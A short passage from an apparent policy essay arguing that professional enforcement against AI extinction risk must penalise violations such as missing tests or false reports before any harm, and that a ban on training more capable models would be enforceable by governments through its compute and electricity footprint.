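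Enforcement for long-run risk also has to come before the harm. A board can suspend a surgeon after a patient dies, which deters other surgeons. Nobody could impose a penalty after extinction, so penalties have to apply to a missing test, a false report or a run that continued after a failure, even if no harm followed. People tend to find it harsh to end someone's career over a system that turned out to work perfectly. But a board that waived penalties in those cases would punish only the violators whose systems happened to cause harm, and would have no way to deter the most serious failure, extinction.

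A ban on training more capable models could be enforced without considering anyone's beliefs. Such training takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so it is easier to detect than a deleted test result. The difficulty is getting practitioners or the public to agree to a ban. If they did, a government could order a company to stop training, which a professional society has no power to do.
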